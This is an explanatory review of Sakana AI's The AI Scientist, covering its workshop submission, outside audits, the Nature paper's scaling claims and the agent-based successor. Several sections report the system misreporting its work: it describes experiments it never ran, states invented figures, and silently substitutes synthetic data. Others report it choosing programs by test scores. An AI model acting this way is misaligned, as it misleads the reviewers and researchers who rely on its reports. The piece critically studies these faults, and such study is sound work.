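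This undermines the main conclusion. A test of compositional generalization has to use combinations the network has never seen, and this one used almost none. The experiment measured how well the network fitted its training data, so it could not have shown an improvement in generalization even if the penalty had worked. The original proposal named two public benchmarks designed for this purpose, SCAN and COGS, but the paper used neither.

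The finding about operators is also narrower than it seems. In the data-generating function that Lu and colleagues show, every expression has two digits and one operator, so more "operator complexity" can only mean that the program picks the operator from a longer list. But the paper describes expressions with "varying numbers of operators", and the reviewer who praised the finding thought the expressions varied in length.

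The AI Scientist drew the wrong conclusion from another result in the paper. It had tried adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at all the symbols it has read. It wrote in the appendix that accuracy stayed about the same, but the accompanying figure showed 100% accuracy with attention, well above the plain LSTM. When the team repeated the experiment, the network scored 100% with attention and 85% without it. With the numbers 10 to 19 instead of 1 to 9, the scores were 56% and 0%.

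The team's comments also point out many smaller errors. The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues instead of to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. One caption mentions accuracy where the graph shows loss, and several settings listed in the appendix differ from those in the code. The team still judged the paper technically sound enough for a workshop, which seems generous, given that the test could not answer the paper's question.

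### The two rejected papers

The label noise paper is about calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where each group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, all with similar confidence. $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. The AI Scientist trained image classifiers on data with deliberately wrong labels to see how the errors affected calibration. The question is sensible, and the team found that the code for the measure was correct.

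The write-up was much worse. It reports that temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting overconfident models, brought only limited improvements, but the system had written the code for it and never used it. Lu and colleagues suspect that the language model writing the paper saw the plans and the code and didn't notice that the experiment had never been run. The write-up also says that the error reached 0.35, when the graph shows at most 0.24, and that training lasted 100 passes through the data, when it lasted 20 or 30.

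The pest paper is presented as a study of how image classifiers cope with real farms, but its tests consisted of blurring, shifting and recolouring photographs. A section on "multi-dataset training" describes separate models, each trained on a single dataset of satellite images, medical images or everyday objects. The team found an earlier program that trained one model on all three datasets, but it had crashed. The AI Scientist kept the simpler program because it ran, but still used the more ambitious description in the paper. This failure is natural for a tree search that rewards working code, because departing from the original plan can make a program easier to run.

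The workshop reviewers had no access to this history, but they found many problems in the papers themselves. One called the label noise paper unfinished because of its missing references and unreadable figures, and asked what effect temperature scaling had had. A reviewer of the pest paper pointed out that nobody had tested the model on a farm. The question marks in place of citations are odd, because the team's final check was supposed to filter out such drafts. Either the check was loose or the remaining drafts were no better.

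### What the reviewers caught and missed

The reviewers ranked the papers reasonably well. They preferred the same paper as the team and rejected two with serious faults, at a workshop that accepted most submissions.

The reviewers had only the manuscripts, though, and without the code they could not see the overlap between training and test data or the switch from hidden states to embeddings. The reviewer who gave a 7 discusses a method that the system never ran. The attention result was in the appendix, but the same reviewer apparently missed it, writing that the paper tested only one architecture and suggesting transformers because of their attention mechanism. Idle Words blames overloaded reviewers who give papers too little time. Reviewers with more time would probably have caught the attention error, but not the duplicates in the data.

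The choice of workshop also matters because this one focused on negative results. If researchers claim that a method works, others will try it and may discover that it doesn't. They are less likely to check a report that a method failed, though a flawed experiment can produce a failure as easily as a bad idea can. Sakana AI defends the choice by arguing, correctly, that science needs a place to publish negative results and suffers when researchers publish only their successes. But a negative result is informative only if the experiment could have come out positive.

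Nobody audited the code behind the other 40 submissions, and some of them may contain similar mistakes. If so, the system did about as well as many of the people it competed with. The test cannot show whether this is true because it compared only the manuscripts.

### Carl and Zochi

Two other companies, Autoscience and Intology, ran similar experiments at about the same time, submitting work by their systems Carl and Zochi. Lu and colleagues argue that neither effort was as automated as The AI Scientist. By their account, people wrote the related work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. Sakana AI quotes Autoscience's admission that people also polished the language and corrected citations and formatting. With Zochi, people steered the experiments and made the final figures, and Intology presented the process as a collaboration between humans and AI.

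The venues also differed. Carl's papers went to ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which has lower standards than most workshops. Their reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted them anyway because it aims to be inclusive. Carl's papers got further than The AI Scientist's in one respect, because they received a final decision.

These descriptions come from a competitor with an interest in being first, although the human editing is a real difference. Lu and colleagues count writing and editing as human intervention but treat their own choice of three drafts out of 37 as management. A fair comparison would also count the drafts that Autoscience and Intology discarded. Lu and colleagues do not give those numbers, and they note that neither system is openly available for others to check.

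Lu and colleagues have softened their claim to be first. In the introduction to a preprint of their Nature paper, they called their result "the first instance" of a fully AI-generated paper passing peer review, but they changed this to "an example" in the published version.

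## What outside researchers found when they tested it

Sakana AI published the code of both versions, so outside researchers can run the system on their own topics and read all of its output. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the template-based version on a task in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined whether the template-free version follows basic rules of sound experimentation. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared six automated research systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist.

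| First published | Version | Language models | Task | Amount tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Template-based | GPT-4o | Make a film recommender use less energy | 12 ideas, 7 papers |
| September 2025 | Template-free | Public defaults, but o3-mini wrote the code | Classify sequences of coloured shapes | 2,000 ideas, 60 experimental runs, 400 selection trials |
| May 2026 | Both | GPT-4o for the first version; GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini for the second | Redo eight prize-winning papers from a short description | Up to 8 papers per version |

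### A recommender system that should use less energy

The AI Scientist needed a template, although Beel and colleagues had assumed that a prompt alone would be enough. Installation took five hours, and a third-year bachelor's student then spent about 15 hours writing the template. The team spent roughly ten more hours working on example ideas, reading the output and refining the results. Excluding installation, that is about 3.5 hours of human work per finished paper.

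The template trains FunkSVD, a simple method for predicting how a person will rate a film. Each person $u$ gets a short list of numbers $p_u$, each film $i$ gets a list $q_i$, and the predicted rating is their product, $\hat r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i$. The measure of error over $N$ held-back ratings is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)} (r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2}.$$

The system proposed ten ideas for saving energy, and its novelty check passed all of them and the two examples that people had supplied. At least four of the twelve, including both human examples, describe known techniques. The clearest case is e-fold cross-validation, which Beel's own group had published in 2024. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into $k$ parts and trains $k$ times, testing on a different part each time. The e-fold variant saves energy by adjusting the number of rounds. Semantic Scholar lists papers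 that use this exact term, yet the idea passed the check and the finished paper cited none of them. The check relies on GPT-4o to generate a good search query, and these papers were probably too recent to be in its training data.

Whether the other known ideas count as novel is more debatable. Micro-batching, which updates a model after small groups of examples, is standard in machine learning, but Beel and colleagues accept that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems. The check had also rejected some ideas in earlier trials.

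Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors that the system could not repair. The developers themselves did worse with GPT-4o, turning 43 of 154 ideas into papers, so the failures do not suggest that the outside researchers set the system up badly. The template-free version works on many programs at once, so one crash no longer ends a project.

Some of the code that ran was also wrong. In the e-fold experiment, the system planned to compare $e$ = 2, 3, 4 and 5 but left $e$ at 2 throughout. It then reported that e-fold beat k-fold, the standard procedure, without ever running k-fold. At best, e-fold can match k-fold while using less energy. Leaving $e$ unchanged was GPT-4o's mistake, but the pipeline probably contributed to the missing comparison. In their published prompt, Lu and colleagues tell the model that it already has the baseline results and need not rerun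 the baseline. That works for most ideas, but an idea that changes how researchers measure accuracy needs a new baseline, and this template contained only one fixed split of the data.

Beel and colleagues also measured how much the system changed their code. The first round of edits added 8% more characters on average, and later rounds added 2% or less. The researchers took this as a sign of limited adaptability, but the measure is crude because an edit such as changing a 2 to a 3 adds no characters.

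The seven papers had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references were from 2020 or later. The pipeline allows twenty rounds of citation search, so the short lists are due more to how GPT-4o used its searches than to any limit in the design. Four papers had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or invented numbers. One presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success, even though memory use had increased.

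The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven. It reasonably objected to the use of a single small dataset but overlooked the missing sections and the flawed results. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted, though the published breakdown of those nine does not quite add up. Lu and colleagues had also found GPT-4o too strict, and later replaced it with the more lenient o4-mini.

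Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They still call the system, which produces a paper for about $6 in API fees, a significant leap. They consider its faults technical hurdles that later systems will probably overcome. Until then, they want conferences to reject papers written entirely by AI. Their test covered one topic, one dataset and one template, and it used GPT-4o, which was not the strongest model available to the system. Lu and colleagues acknowledge many of the same faults in the Nature supplement, including failed experiments, subtle coding errors, poor citations and invented details.

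### Four ways to inflate a result

PNAS published the study by Luo and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, in October 2026. They looked for four faults that make a method seem better than it is:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** testing only on datasets that produce good scores.
- **Data leakage:** letting information from the test data into training.
- **Metric misuse:** reporting only the most flattering measures.
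- **Post-hoc selection bias:** trying many variants and reporting the one with the best test result.

Luo and colleagues invented a task for these tests, because a language model may have memorised results on well-known datasets or may choose them for their popularity. A program receives a sequence of coloured shapes and has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". They gave the task to the template-free version of The AI Scientist and to Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system. They used OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the experiment code in the public version of The AI Scientist.

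To test how The AI Scientist chooses benchmarks, the researchers gave it 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, labeled with random five-letter names, and asked it to pick four. They collected 1,000 ideas, then repeated the test with the best known score shown next to each dataset. Without the scores, The AI Scientist chose about evenly from all levels of difficulty, and the easiest fifth of the datasets made up 18% of its choices. With the scores, that share rose to 47%. A high score indicates that a dataset is easy, but it also leaves little room to beat the record, so choosing such datasets inflates raw accuracy more than it helps a new method stand out. About two thirds of the ideas named no benchmark, although the prompt had asked for benchmarks.

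The leakage test used wrong labels. If a share $\eta$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a program that gets a fraction $a$ of the true answers right should score

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta,$$

which is at most $1-\eta$ when $\eta$ is below one half. With 20% wrong labels, a score far above 80% means that something is amiss. Four of The AI Scientist's 20 runs reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, and a fifth edged over its limit at 80.3%. The code showed no use of test data in training. In these five runs, the system had instead used part of the data or made its own, and the papers sometimes failed to mention it.

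Luo and colleagues suspect that the system makes up data because its internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores, but its instructions are a simpler explanation. In the prompt for the first program, Lu and colleagues tell the model to get something simple working and to "create synthetic data if needed". The configuration file that Gaddipati and colleagues reproduce also has a setting for the number of synthetic datasets. Making up data is therefore largely a fault of the pipeline, which its developers could fix by forbidding it whenever a person supplies a dataset. The instructions don't explain why the system fails to report the made-up data, because the writing prompt requires an accurate account of the experiments.

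For the third fault, Luo and colleagues needed two measures that were equally reasonable. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes:

$$\mathrm{SWA}=\frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{I}(y_i=\hat y_i)}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)},$$

where $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in sequence $S_i$ and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other measure, CWA, does the same for colours. By putting wrong labels on the most varied sequences, the researchers could lower either score and see whether the system left it out.

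The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In two runs it reported only SWA, which was the lower score both times, so it was not selecting the better result. In the other 16 runs, it used neither measure and substituted something else, such as the training loss. The design causes this too, because the pipeline asks a language model to define the measures after the idea phase, even if a person has already specified them.

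The last test gave the strongest result. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects, each with five candidate experiments that they could rank clearly from best to worst, and asked the component that selects experiments to choose one. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked again. Each version of the test had 200 trials. The table shows how often the component chose each candidate, with the candidates ranked by their training and validation results:

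| Test scores | Best candidate | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Reversed | 31.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores clearly influence the choice of program, and this makes the final score too high. Suppose five programs all have a true accuracy of 80% and are each tested on 1,000 examples. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Programs tested on the same examples tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but a search through dozens of programs increases it.

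The reversed scores were artificial, because a candidate with the worst validation results rarely has the best test result. The experiment shows that the selection can be biased in this way, but not how much the bias has inflated results in real papers. Lu and colleagues concede in general terms that the system's experiments lack rigour, and they expect better models to fix many of its faults. A better model might ignore the test scores, but a pipeline that hid them until the end would not have to rely on the model to do so.

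### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a list of things to check. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 74% of the time. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. The researchers had planted some of the faults, including the leakage, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

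Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. If one paper in ten had a given fault, more than three quarters of the auditor's flags would be wrong, so a person would have to check them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fairly small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and check the code and complete logs of any study an AI system carried out. They also want developers to test their systems for the four faults. The developers' audit of the workshop paper supports this advice, because the overlap between training and test data was visible only in the code. The template-free version already saves most of the necessary material in its experimental journal. Shah, one of the three researchers, is optimistic about AI-driven discovery but worries about a flood of poor AI-generated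 studies, according to Undark (2026).

### A replication benchmark

Gaddipati and colleagues took eight papers that won awards at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference, and reduced each to a description of its hypotheses, experiments and findings. Each system had to write a paper from this material. Three AI reviewers then judged the generated papers, and human experts read only those the AI reviewers accepted.

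None of the template-free version's papers were accepted, which Gaddipati and colleagues attribute mainly to poor writing. None of the template-based version's papers reached the human experts either. Its scores are missing from the published review results, so its papers may have been among the eight that were too short for review.

The template-free version's papers were the most similar in wording to the originals, averaging 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. But this version had received the original abstracts and keywords, and Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that the similarity mostly reflects how much information each system started with.

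The benchmark is weak evidence about the system's research ability. Two of the eight papers are position papers, one on peer review and one on AI safety, and do not suit a system built to run experiments. The AI reviewers' overall scores agreed only weakly with those of the human experts, and nobody checked the underlying experiments. The test also appeared in May 2026 but used models from 2024 and early 2025.

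### The grokking idea that people published later

Against the charge that the system recycles known ideas, Lu and colleagues point to the grokking paper whose idea a human team later published. It began as the 22nd of 50 ideas in a run with Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it connects grokking with minimum description length. According to this principle, the best model $M$ of some data $D$ is the one that minimises

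$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

the length of the model's own description plus the length of the data's description once the model is known. A network that memorises its examples needs a long description, while one that has found the rule behind them needs a short one. The AI Scientist proposed to track a network's complexity during training and see whether it drops when grokking begins.

The system's paper appeared with the August 2024 preprint, four months before the human team posted *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss et al., 2024), which the journal Physica D later published. Lu and colleagues say the research community celebrated the human paper. They admit that it was better executed and that their example is anecdotal.

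The dates rule out copying from the human paper, but the idea had precursors. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a 2023 paper that DeMoss and colleagues cite, had already linked grokking to more efficient solutions. They also cite Jorma Rissanen's 1978 paper on the principle of describing data as briefly as possible. The AI Scientist's paper, which Lu and colleagues reprint, cites Ian Goodfellow and colleagues for that principle instead. It also wrongly credits the information bottleneck, a related theory by Naftali Tishby and colleagues, to Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, who are known for their work on attention.

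The system scored this idea 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 9 for novelty. At least nine other ideas in the run got the same scores, so the scores could not single this one out. The novelty check rejected one idea in that run, which applied the well-known "lottery ticket" theory of small subnetworks to grokking. The check can evidently detect a famous idea, but the e-fold case shows that it can miss an obscure one even when the name is identical.

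### Which faults remain with newer models

Lu and colleagues attribute many of the system's failures to the models available at the time and expect problems with coding, debugging and consistency to disappear soon. They are less confident about progress in producing truly original ideas and judging which results are worth pursuing. Tests of other systems with much newer models partly support these expectations.

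Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors and caught its own fabrications. But the researchers who wrote the original papers scored its work 2 and 1 out of 6. The system settled on a hypothesis too early, stuck with a method that did not work, and judged its own results too generously. Some researchers blame the surrounding software and think tighter controls would solve part of the problem.

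Other results are less encouraging about accuracy. *Into the Unknown* (Kim et al., 2026) tested nine recent agents, which wrote 135 follow-up studies to published papers. None of the studies met all three of the benchmark's conditions, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that only 21 passed the check for research integrity. That check is strict, since a paper fails if it misses a single criterion, and an AI judge applied it. But its criteria include whether the reported numbers match the recorded results and whether the described method matches the code, and The AI Scientist's papers had often failed on these points.

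## The Nature paper of March 2026: better models and more computing

Lu and colleagues expect better language models to fix many of The AI Scientist's faults, and most of their evidence for this is in the Nature paper. The two preprints had already described both versions of the system and the workshop test. The Nature paper added the rebuilt Automated Reviewer, its test on ICLR's 2025 decisions, and two experiments that use the reviewer's scores to measure progress. One varies the language model, and the other varies how many experiments the system can run.

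### Newer models, higher scores

For the first experiment, Lu and colleagues had the system write papers with a range of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The oldest one on their graph is GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, and the newest are Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, from mid-2025. They plotted the Automated Reviewer's scores against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line, which slopes upward with

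$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2} = 0.517.$$

Here $y_i$ is a score, $\hat y_i$ is the line's prediction for it and $\bar y$ is the average score. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The rest comes from differences between models of similar age, differences between ideas, and chance. If scores had no relation to release dates, the probability of a fit at least this close (the P value) would be below 0.00001.

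Each point on the graph comes from only three ideas. In the template-free version, the system wrote two papers on each idea, so a point is the average of six papers. In the template-based version it wrote one on each, so a point is the average of three. The graph has 13 labels, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear twice, probably because they ran in both versions. (The list of models in Lu and colleagues' supplement doesn't quite match. It includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has no label, and omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has one.)

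The P value looks stronger than it should. With only 13 observations, an R² of 0.517 would give a P of about 0.006. A P below 0.00001 would take roughly 30 observations, so Lu and colleagues presumably fitted the line to individual papers or reviews. But papers on the same idea by the same model tend to share strengths and faults, so counting them as independent exaggerates the certainty. Even a P of 0.006 would be decent evidence that the trend is real.

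The scores are still low. Lu and colleagues write that papers by recent models approach borderline acceptability for a workshop, which they equate in the supplement with a 4, or "borderline reject", on the conference scale. Papers by the best model in the template-based runs of 2024 averaged about 3.

### More experiments, slightly higher scores

The second experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout, in the template-free version, and varied the number of nodes in the tree search. The budgets were 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, each split evenly between stage 3 (the main experiments) and stage 4 (the ablations).

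To compare budgets fairly, Lu and colleagues reused the results of stage 3. For the budget of 8, for example, they considered only the first four nodes of stage 3, let the system pick the best one, and ran stage 4 from there with four new nodes. All the budgets therefore share the same three ideas and early work, so an unusually easy idea would raise every score and could not create the upward trend.

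Scores rose with the budget, and Lu and colleagues call the correlation strong, but the gain is small. The score axis of their graph runs only from 3.2 to 4.0, so eight times as many nodes raised the average by less than one point out of ten. However, the budgets leave out stages 1 and 2. If those stages used the same settings as in the model comparison, the whole search grew only from about 40 nodes to about 70, so the gain took less extra computing than the eightfold increase suggests.

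The error bars on this graph are probably too short. Each point averages 30 scores, but these come from six papers that the Automated Reviewer graded five times each. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between ideas, $\sigma_p^2$ the variance between papers on the same idea, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between reviews of the same paper, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_i^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{6}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{30}}.$$

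Treating the 30 scores as independent means dividing all three variances by 30. If the reviewer always gave a paper the same score, and ideas made no difference to the scores, the true error would be $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times the published error.

Some of the gain may also be luck. A larger search has more chances to find a lucky result as well as a good experiment, and the Automated Reviewer cannot distinguish the two from the manuscript alone. Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from luck.

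### Do these results predict better versions?

Lu and colleagues write that the first trend "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable. Sakana AI goes further and calls it "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, this term usually refers to an equation such as

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b},$$

which links a model's loss $L$ to the amount of computing $C$ used in training, with constants $a$ and $b$ that researchers fit to data. Such equations are useful for forecasting because they have held over many orders of magnitude, and because developers can decide to increase $C$. A release date is not something anyone can increase, and the Nature graph covers two years.

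Release date is still a reasonable stand-in for ability, because newer models are generally better. Papers did improve when newer models wrote them, but the trend is hard to extrapolate because release dates don't show which ability mattered. If newer models mainly crash less often, the gains will shrink once crashes are rare, but if they mainly reason better about evidence, the gains could continue for a long time. The graph also fits a single line to both versions of the system, so if the older models ran mostly in the template-based version, part of the rise may be due to the new pipeline.

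Using the system's own reviewer raises a different concern. Its leniency toward weak papers cannot create a trend by itself, because it applies to old and new models alike, but an error that increasingly favors newer models could. Newer models write more smoothly, and smooth prose can hide a bad experiment. The reviewer, o4-mini, was also released together with o3, one of the newest models on the graph, and may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own.

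Human grading would have settled this, but Lu and colleagues report none for the papers on the graph. They read papers by four models from the template-based runs themselves, which provides a partial check. They ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's papers first, GPT-4o's second and Llama's last, and say the Automated Reviewer's scores confirm this ranking. The scores give the same first and last place, but DeepSeek Coder scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on two of the three templates.

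Each point is unreliable because it rests on only three ideas per model, so the graph cannot show whether, say, o3 writes better papers than Claude Sonnet 4. The overall trend is more reliable, since random errors partly cancel out over a dozen models. The narrow range of topics may be a bigger problem. Lu and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA for both graphs, and progress on studies of shortcut learning may not carry over to other kinds of research.

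The results are good evidence that newer models made the papers look better to an imperfect reviewer, but weak evidence about how far the improvement will go. Lu and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of $2^{18/7}$, or about six, in 18 months. This trend supports their expectation that coding problems will soon fade, but they warn that models may remain easy to fool and confidently wrong. The later test by Kapoor and colleagues, which used a much newer system, fits both predictions fairly well.

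### How scientists received the paper

Nature's editors explained their decision to publish in an editorial, reprinted in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research- institutions!* (2026). They called the workshop paper's finding underwhelming and said they were interested in how the system had produced it. To judge the effect of AI research assistants on science, they considered it essential to know how these assistants work and where they fail.

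According to the editors, peer review led the researchers to describe more of the system's weaknesses, discuss ethics more fully, and tone down their claims about automating the whole research process, since people had helped filter the output. Lu and colleagues also dropped the preprint's description of the system as "the first pipeline" to automate science from end to end.

Nature names Lu Chen, Julian Togelius and Kai Yu as three of the referees. NYU Tandon's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Togelius, a professor at New York University, has voiced concern about how AI systems that read the literature and generate hypotheses will affect the role of human researchers.

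Other scientists were mostly lukewarm. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that the approach lacked "any real novelty". Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. The acceptance rate supports her point, since an average author submitting three papers would expect about two acceptances and would get one or none only 22% of the time.

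In *AI researchers are coming*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, Sachs (2026) quotes Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, who pointed out that not all scientists regard a workshop paper as a proper peer-reviewed article. Iryna Gurevych, a computer scientist, thought the greatest risk was trusting AI-generated results too much. Sachs also reports that the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett fear a "monoculture of science" in which researchers favour the questions that suit AI. Nature's editors mention some evidence for this from a Tsinghua University study, which found that researchers who adopt AI become more productive but study fewer topics.

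### The flood of papers and the rules against it

The most common fear is that cheap papers will overwhelm peer review. Lu and colleagues list this among their concerns. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers will probably "make things much worse". Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist* reports that Jevin West, who studies science itself, warned of journals filling up with papers of modest originality.

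Conferences were already struggling with the number of submissions. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about twice as many papers as the year before. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, so at least two thirds of them had not served the previous year. Verma notes that the surge coincided with rapid progress in language models. The figures don't show how many of the papers a machine wrote, and people who use AI to write faster may account for far more of them than fully automated systems do.

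A higher volume of papers can also make the literature less reliable. Nature's editors warn of automated "P hacking", in which a program varies an analysis until a result looks statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist have a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of producing at least one false positive. A system like The AI Scientist can run twenty tests overnight that a person would have to run by hand, and then write up the best one.

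Sui says that ICLR's main conference has strict rules against purely AI-written papers and requires authors who use AI to state how. Nature requires authors to be open about their use of language models and does not accept a model as an author, according to an extract from its editorial in Information for Practice's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026). When a model contributes to the creative part of a study, the journal encourages researchers to submit transcripts of the prompts and responses. Luo and colleagues recommend something similar, but they would make complete logs compulsory.

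These rules depend on honesty because journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI-written text, as Sui admits. Sakana AI watermarks its papers and wants others to do the same, but this only identifies papers whose makers choose to disclose their use of AI. The distinction between a purely AI-written paper and an assisted one is also hard to apply. For example, Intology says that a paper by Zochi passed peer review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but people had checked the results and corresponded with the reviewers.

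At its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. King and Worthington describe this as the largest use of AI reviewers so far. Aaron Schein, who helped organise the workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's papers, doubts that anyone can stop people from generating papers. Jeff Clune expects "a lot of slop and garbage" in the short term, followed by AI systems that are much better at science than people.

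### Conceptual leaps

Clune's prediction depends on original ideas as well as reliable code. In the Nature paper, Lu and colleagues write that it is unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps of science. Undark cites two earlier studies that gave some grounds for doubt. One concluded that ChatGPT-4 could make only incremental discoveries. In the other, published in Science Immunology in 2025, chatbots summarised the vaccine literature accurately but failed to propose insightful hypotheses or experiments. Both studies tested chatbots that are now well out of date.

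More impressive results followed in 2026. Nature's editors mention a theoretical physics preprint to which OpenAI's GPT-5 made an essential contribution. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist who was not involved in the work, called it "journal-level research". In May, Nature published papers on two systems for biomedical research, Co-Scientist and Robin. Nature Asia reports that Robin proposed a follow-up study that led to a possible new drug target. Both teams stress that they designed their systems to work with scientists throughout the research.

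In September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a dispute over such announcements. AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope, while critics say new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

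The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the strongest evidence against the doubt in the Nature paper. AI systems solved famous problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Such problems usually resist every known method, so it is hard to argue that AI can only make small variations on existing work. But the results came from other systems and from models more than a year newer than any on the Nature graph, so they do not show that The AI Scientist's pipeline can do the same.

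Mathematics also avoids some of the difficulties that The AI Scientist faces. People had already posed the famous problems and agreed that they were important, and a computer can often check whether a proof is valid. The AI Scientist has to choose its own question, and no program can certify that the question matters or that an experiment really tests it. The workshop paper's experiment did not really test its question.

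## The successor of October 2026: coordinating coding agents

The template-free version used language models for one small job at a time, such as writing a program or reading a graph. By 2026, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could work through a large codebase for hours, running experiments and fixing their own errors. Sakana AI rebuilt its system around these agents. Lange and colleagues call the new system The Agentic Scientist, and it mostly controls what each agent works on, what it may see and how its work is checked.

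An agent that codes well does not necessarily do good research. Given a program and a score to improve, an agent tends to make a small change, keep it if the score rises, and repeat, a process called hill climbing. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch does this deliberately. Its agent edits training code, runs short experiments and keeps the edits that lower the loss on held-out data (*The Little Scientist*, 2026). This can produce a better program without testing any idea about why it is better. Lange and colleagues warn that such agents may merely tune hyperparameters. They also criticize their own earlier versions for checking only loosely whether the code implemented the idea.

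| Part | Template-free version | The Agentic Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A broad topic | A working program and a way to score changes to it |
| Ideas | A short research proposal | A hypothesis, plan and checklist for every cycle |
| Literature search | For ideas and for the paper | Built in only for the paper, though agents can use the web |
| Writing code | A model returns a whole program in one response | A coding agent edits files and runs them |
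| Exploration | Tree search in four stages | Parallel workers, each improving its own best program |
| Choosing the best program | A language model's judgement | A numerical score |
| Ablations | The last stage of the search | A separate phase after the search |
| Checking the paper | Rounds of revision, with comments on figures | Links from claims to evidence, and an audit in each round |

The successor returns to a numerical score, which the developers had dropped in 2025. A score makes progress easy to measure, but somebody must first turn the question into a task that a program can grade.

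### Turning a question into a task

A task has up to four parts. The initial program is the baseline. The search evaluator checks whether a modified program is valid and scores it. An optional final evaluator tests the program chosen at the end, and a machine-readable contract sets the rules for all of them.

A person can write these parts or give the system a research brief. If the system gets a brief, one agent designs the experiment, another reviews and repairs the design, and a third writes the programs. The system then runs quick tests, and a language model checks whether the task still fits the scientific question and whether the search and final evaluators use different data. Separating the data addresses the fault that the Carnegie Mellon researchers found in the template-free version, where test scores influenced which program the system selected.

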